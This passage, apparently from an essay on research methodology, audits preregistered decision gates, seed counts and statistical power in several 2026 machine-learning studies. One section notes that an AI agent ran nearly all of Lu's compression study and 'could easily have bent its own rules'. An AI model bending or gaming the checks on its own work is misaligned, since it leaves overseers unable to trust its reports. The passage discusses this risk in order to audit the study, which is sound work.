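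Howe also tested a pattern found by accident. Howe had been using the appearance of the previous-token head to predict when a model would learn to copy, assuming a fixed delay between the two events, but a registered experiment showed that the delay changed with the training settings. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe noticed that the head appeared, in the median run, 84 per cent of the way to the moment of learning. Howe wrote down a prediction interval based on that pattern, then trained five new models at a new learning rate. All five results fell inside the interval. This is encouraging, but five successes alone rule out only a success rate below about 55 per cent.

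The ten-seed team could do something similar. Suppose it concludes from the first three models that the circuit has a third head. It can register the new definition and test it on only seven fresh models. With the five-of-seven threshold discussed earlier, the team would find 85 per cent of common mechanisms.

A registered rule is frozen, so it can forbid an experiment that everyone would like to see. A new registration with new seeds takes more time and compute than continuing, which can be a serious obstacle for a team with a small budget.

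### Fixed seeds and second attempts

Liu and Tan's study is one of the strictest of 2026. They tested their method with 18 seeds and promised not to add more. The method would pass only if it improved accuracy by an average of at least 0.8 points on a 100-point scale and two kinds of 95 per cent interval lay above zero. They would repeat the test with a second language model only if the method passed. Software hid the scores during training so nobody could react to them. The method improved accuracy by 0.92 points, which was a pass, and by 1.29 points with the second model.

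However, a rule against adding seeds doesn't stop a team from registering another test. The day before, Liu and Tan had registered a nine-seed test of a simpler version of the method, which narrowly failed the same rule. They then changed the method and doubled the number of seeds. If the method has no effect, each test has at most a 2.5 per cent chance of a false positive, so two independent tests have up to a 4.9 per cent chance of producing at least one. New seeds also don't correct for luck in the choice of test questions, since the benchmark has only one official test set.

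Liu and Tan disclose all this, and they had promised to abandon the whole line of work if the second test failed, which limits the number of attempts. After the redesigned version passed, they ran the simpler one on the same 18 seeds and it gained 1.14 points, more than the redesigned version had. So the nine-seed failure was probably a missed effect. Their rule makes such misses likely when a method's true improvement is near the threshold. If the true improvement is exactly 0.8 points, the observed average will fall short about half the time.

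In *Causal Structure Is Inducible but Functionally Decoupled*, Xun (2026) tests whether training labels cause a model to organise its memory by type of evidence. The study's rules, set in advance to deal with near misses, forbid changing thresholds after seeing data, adding seeds or running a second replication. The main test required all six comparisons between labelled and unlabelled models to reach a z-score of 3. Five did, and the sixth reached 2.68.

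Xun recorded the gate as failed. After a marginal miss, the protocol allowed one replication with new seeds, four times as many test questions and the same thresholds. This time all six comparisons passed, with z-scores from 5.0 to 7.9. A single retry can at most double the chance of a false pass, which matters little with a threshold this strict. The replication deserves much more weight than the first attempt, because Xun had designed the six-comparison test after an earlier check failed and first applied it to existing data. In an extra control model, which did not count towards the gate, one of the three comparisons had a z-score of only 2.2.

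### Publishing the gates that stopped something

Papers usually mention the gates a project passed, but the gates it failed are more useful to know about. *Located but Not Releasable*, an attempt to make a small transformer act on causal knowledge that it had but did not use, lists three failures before its main experiments. The first gate required at least 25 of 50 test cases to be measurable, and only 11 were. The second required a similarity of 0.7 between two kinds of internal representation, and all the measured values were below 0.07. The third required a detector to work on unfamiliar data, and its worst result was below chance.

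The project moved to a different design after each of these failures, and the fourth registered attempt located the unused knowledge. The number of attempts is relevant to interpreting that success, but the effect was large enough that it matters little.

The same paper shows how detailed records can correct a mistaken interpretation. A later experiment added a gate inside the model, meant to switch on an intervention when the model needed it. According to the first log entry, the intervention had disturbed the model without helping. The records of individual runs then showed that the gate had not opened once in 2,400 cases, so the intervention had never happened. A final experiment without the gate also fell short, and the planned follow-up was not run because the registered rule barred it.

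Howe keeps a ledger of 11 failures, so readers can see more than the signals that survived. Four entries are registered stopping criteria that fired, and most of the others are predictions or measurement rules that proved wrong. One entry concerns a signal that seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning before a network learned to generalise. In a registered confirmation it raised false alarms, and Howe found that it had mostly been detecting the experimenter's own intervention.

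In *Form, Not Content?*, İşcan (2026) tests whether small programming models can use information about their own errors to fix failed code, with two gates before a final confirmation. Models must first do better with the error information than without it, and then better than with a placebo that has the same layout but no useful content. Effects found during exploration count only if they recur with fresh seeds. On 40 difficult tasks, models solved 10 with real error information and 12 with the placebo. When İşcan trained the error information into the model's weights, the model tied 8–8 with the untrained baseline. İşcan therefore did not run the confirmation stage. İşcan also kept an earlier gain of 6 percentage points on the record but marked it as withdrawn, because it disappeared in a fairer comparison with equal numbers of attempts.

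### A gate can measure the wrong thing

A team can follow a registered rule and still learn nothing if the rule is badly designed. Opus and Lu (2026), in *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, studied grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns to generalise. They trained 64 networks in four groups of 16 to see whether networks in a group became more or less alike when they grokked. The analysis could include a group only if at least 12 of its 16 networks had saved copies from both before and after grokking.

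This gate checked only whether enough files existed, although it sounds like a check on sample size. Of the three groups that could have grokked, one had no complete pairs, one had 11 and one had all 16. Opus and Lu left out the group with 11 and did not extend its training, although the remaining five networks might well have grokked with more time. By calculation, a group where 70 per cent of networks grok within the time limit would pass this gate only 45 per cent of the time. The gate therefore favoured settings where grokking is easy, and Opus and Lu later suggested that the effect they sought might appear mainly in borderline ones.

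The registration also required a calculation of statistical power before the analysis, but Opus and Lu ran it only afterwards. They found that their main test had no power to detect the differences they simulated. Another registered rule required two versions of each calculation, at different numerical precision, to agree to within one part in a million. The expected rounding error was about 57 times that limit, and all 240 comparisons failed. An audit then found that the code for lining up the networks altered what they computed, which invalidated the main measurement anyway.

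Opus and Lu kept the registered rule, reported the outcome as undetermined and listed seven departures from the plan. They were right to do this, but a simulation beforehand could have shown that the study lacked statistical power and that the tolerance was impossible to meet. Before registering a gate, a team should run it on simulated data with and without the effect and count how often each passes. For the ten-seed study, this takes a few lines of code.

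### Auditing Lu's compression programme

Lu's September 2026 paper on shrinking language models with ideas from physics is a good study to audit because it reports so much. With only occasional human supervision, an AI agent did nearly all the work, including proposing the ideas, writing the registrations, running the pilots and giving the verdicts. The same agent could therefore easily have bent its own rules, so the written record is especially important.

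The clearest gate was for the idea that, after a suitable rotation, most of a model's attention weights could be set to zero with little harm. The registered prediction was that this would work for 55 to 75 per cent of the weights, and that the new rotation would beat PCA, a standard method, by "3σ", or three standard deviations. With three seeds per method, this meant the t-value of 4.5 mentioned earlier.

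That test is less strict than a usual three-sigma test. In a normal distribution, the probability of a result at least three standard deviations above the mean is 0.00135. Here, six results and two estimated means leave 4 degrees of freedom, so the probability of a t-value of 4.5 or more is 0.0054, four times as high. The threshold would have to be about 6.6 to match the usual standard.

The actual comparison was even less strict. The three PCA results were identical to three decimal places, because the seeds only repeated the analysis and PCA involves no randomness. Only the three results for the new rotation could be used to estimate random variation, which leaves about 2 degrees of freedom. At that level, a t-value of at least 4.5 has a probability of 0.023 by chance, and a true three-sigma threshold would be about 19.

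The gate was also weak at detecting moderate effects. If both methods vary equally between seeds and the new one is truly better by two standard deviations, its calculated chance of passing is only about one in six. If the comparison method never varies, as happened here, the chance is about 44 per cent. With a proper three-sigma threshold and two methods that both vary, the study would need about ten seeds per method for 80 per cent power. The whole pilot took about 18 minutes, so Lu could easily have run that many.

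The negative result is still convincing for this model and this type of rotation. The new rotation allowed only 5.4 per cent of the weights to be removed, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Even with only three seeds, the 95 per cent interval is about 4.4 to 6.4 per cent, far below the predicted 55. Leaving the weights unrotated allowed slightly more to be removed, 5.8 per cent. The gate would easily have detected the predicted advantage over PCA, which was about 20 percentage points, or 50 times the measured standard deviation. Lu suggests that the rotation failed because it disrupts the way this model encodes word positions.

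The analysis seeds do not show whether the result extends to other training runs. Copies of the same model trained from other seeds are publicly available, so Lu could have checked this without training a new model.

### Passes that meant little

The gates that Lu's ideas passed need more scrutiny than the ones they failed. A second idea was that attention between words fades exponentially with distance, so a model could ignore distant words. One registered criterion required a cutoff based on this idea to beat a simpler cutoff by three standard deviations. It won by 8,989, but the simpler cutoff had made the model almost useless, so beating it proved nothing. Compared with the full model, the new cutoff raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 96 per cent, when the predicted rise was at most 2 per cent. Lu rejected the idea, as the registration required, but a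 gate that used only the comparison in standard deviations would have passed it.

Another check passed at first. Lu had predicted that layers with a certain pattern of attention would also have more varied internal activity. The correlation across the 24 layers of a GPT-2 model was 0.52, above the registered minimum of 0.40. The registered analysis treated repeated seeds as the replications and gave a t-value of 177.6. Treating the layers as the replications gave a z-score of only 2.66, short of three sigma. The t-value is so large because repeating the analysis on the same 24 layers gives nearly the same answer each time.

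Lu later found that, on average, 84 per cent of the text positions used in the attention measurements were padding, filler that brings short texts up to a fixed length. Without the padding, the correlation fell to 0.05 and the z-score to 0.22. More seeds would not have revealed this error, because every seed used the same padded text. Lu reports the original pass, the correction and the loss of the finding.

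The correction also changed the evidence on attention and distance. The registered rule was to drop the exponential idea if a power law fitted best in the middle layer. A power law fitted best in 15 of that layer's 16 heads in the first analysis, but in only four once Lu removed the padding, so this reason for dropping the idea no longer holds. The idea is still rejected, because a loss of 5 per cent in perplexity was enough by itself and because the exponential curve still fitted best in only two of the model's 384 heads.

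### Lu's rules and records

The registered rules for the rotation idea overlapped in some cases and left a gap in others. Lu would drop the idea if fewer than 30 per cent of the weights could be removed, or if PCA did at least as well. A result of 25 per cent with a t-value of 20 would have met the rules for both passing and dropping. A result of 40 per cent with a t-value of 3 would have failed the gate without meeting any of the specific conditions for dropping the idea. The actual result was so poor that these flaws made no difference. Pagadala avoids the problem by using an ordered list of verdicts, including "inconclusive", and applying the first one that matches.

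Two of Lu's registrations also assumed that a standard data set contained a million words or word fragments for calibration, but it contained about 250,000. Outside review did not catch the mistake, which was discovered only when the agent tried to use the data. Lu logged the shortfall as a departure from the plan in both cases.

The evidence for the order of events is the date on each file in Lu's public repository. Lu points out that this assumes nobody has rewritten the history, and suggests outside timestamps for cases where trust is lower. The paper puts the first two pilots and their verdicts between about 21:40 and 21:55 on the same evening, but lists about 18 minutes of computing time for one of them alone. The times are approximate, so this may be only rounding, but it would be worth checking against the logs.

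Lu had also written a program to block publication whenever a registration was missing or late. The paper states that the program is not connected to anything and that there is no evidence it ever was. Even if connected, it would not have helped much. When Lu tested the part that looks for numerical claims, it found none in the paper's own manuscript and misread "50K tokens" as a temperature in kelvin. This disclosure is useful because readers might otherwise have assumed that software had enforced the rules.

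The catalogue is the most valuable part of the record because it includes the 17 negative studies as well as the one exception. A paper that described only the exception would have given readers the impression that ideas from physics work much more often than they did in these studies. Others can also use the catalogue to look for good ideas that the gates wrongly dropped. The best candidates among the 11 studies that the paper does not describe are those that beat their baseline but fell just short of the threshold.
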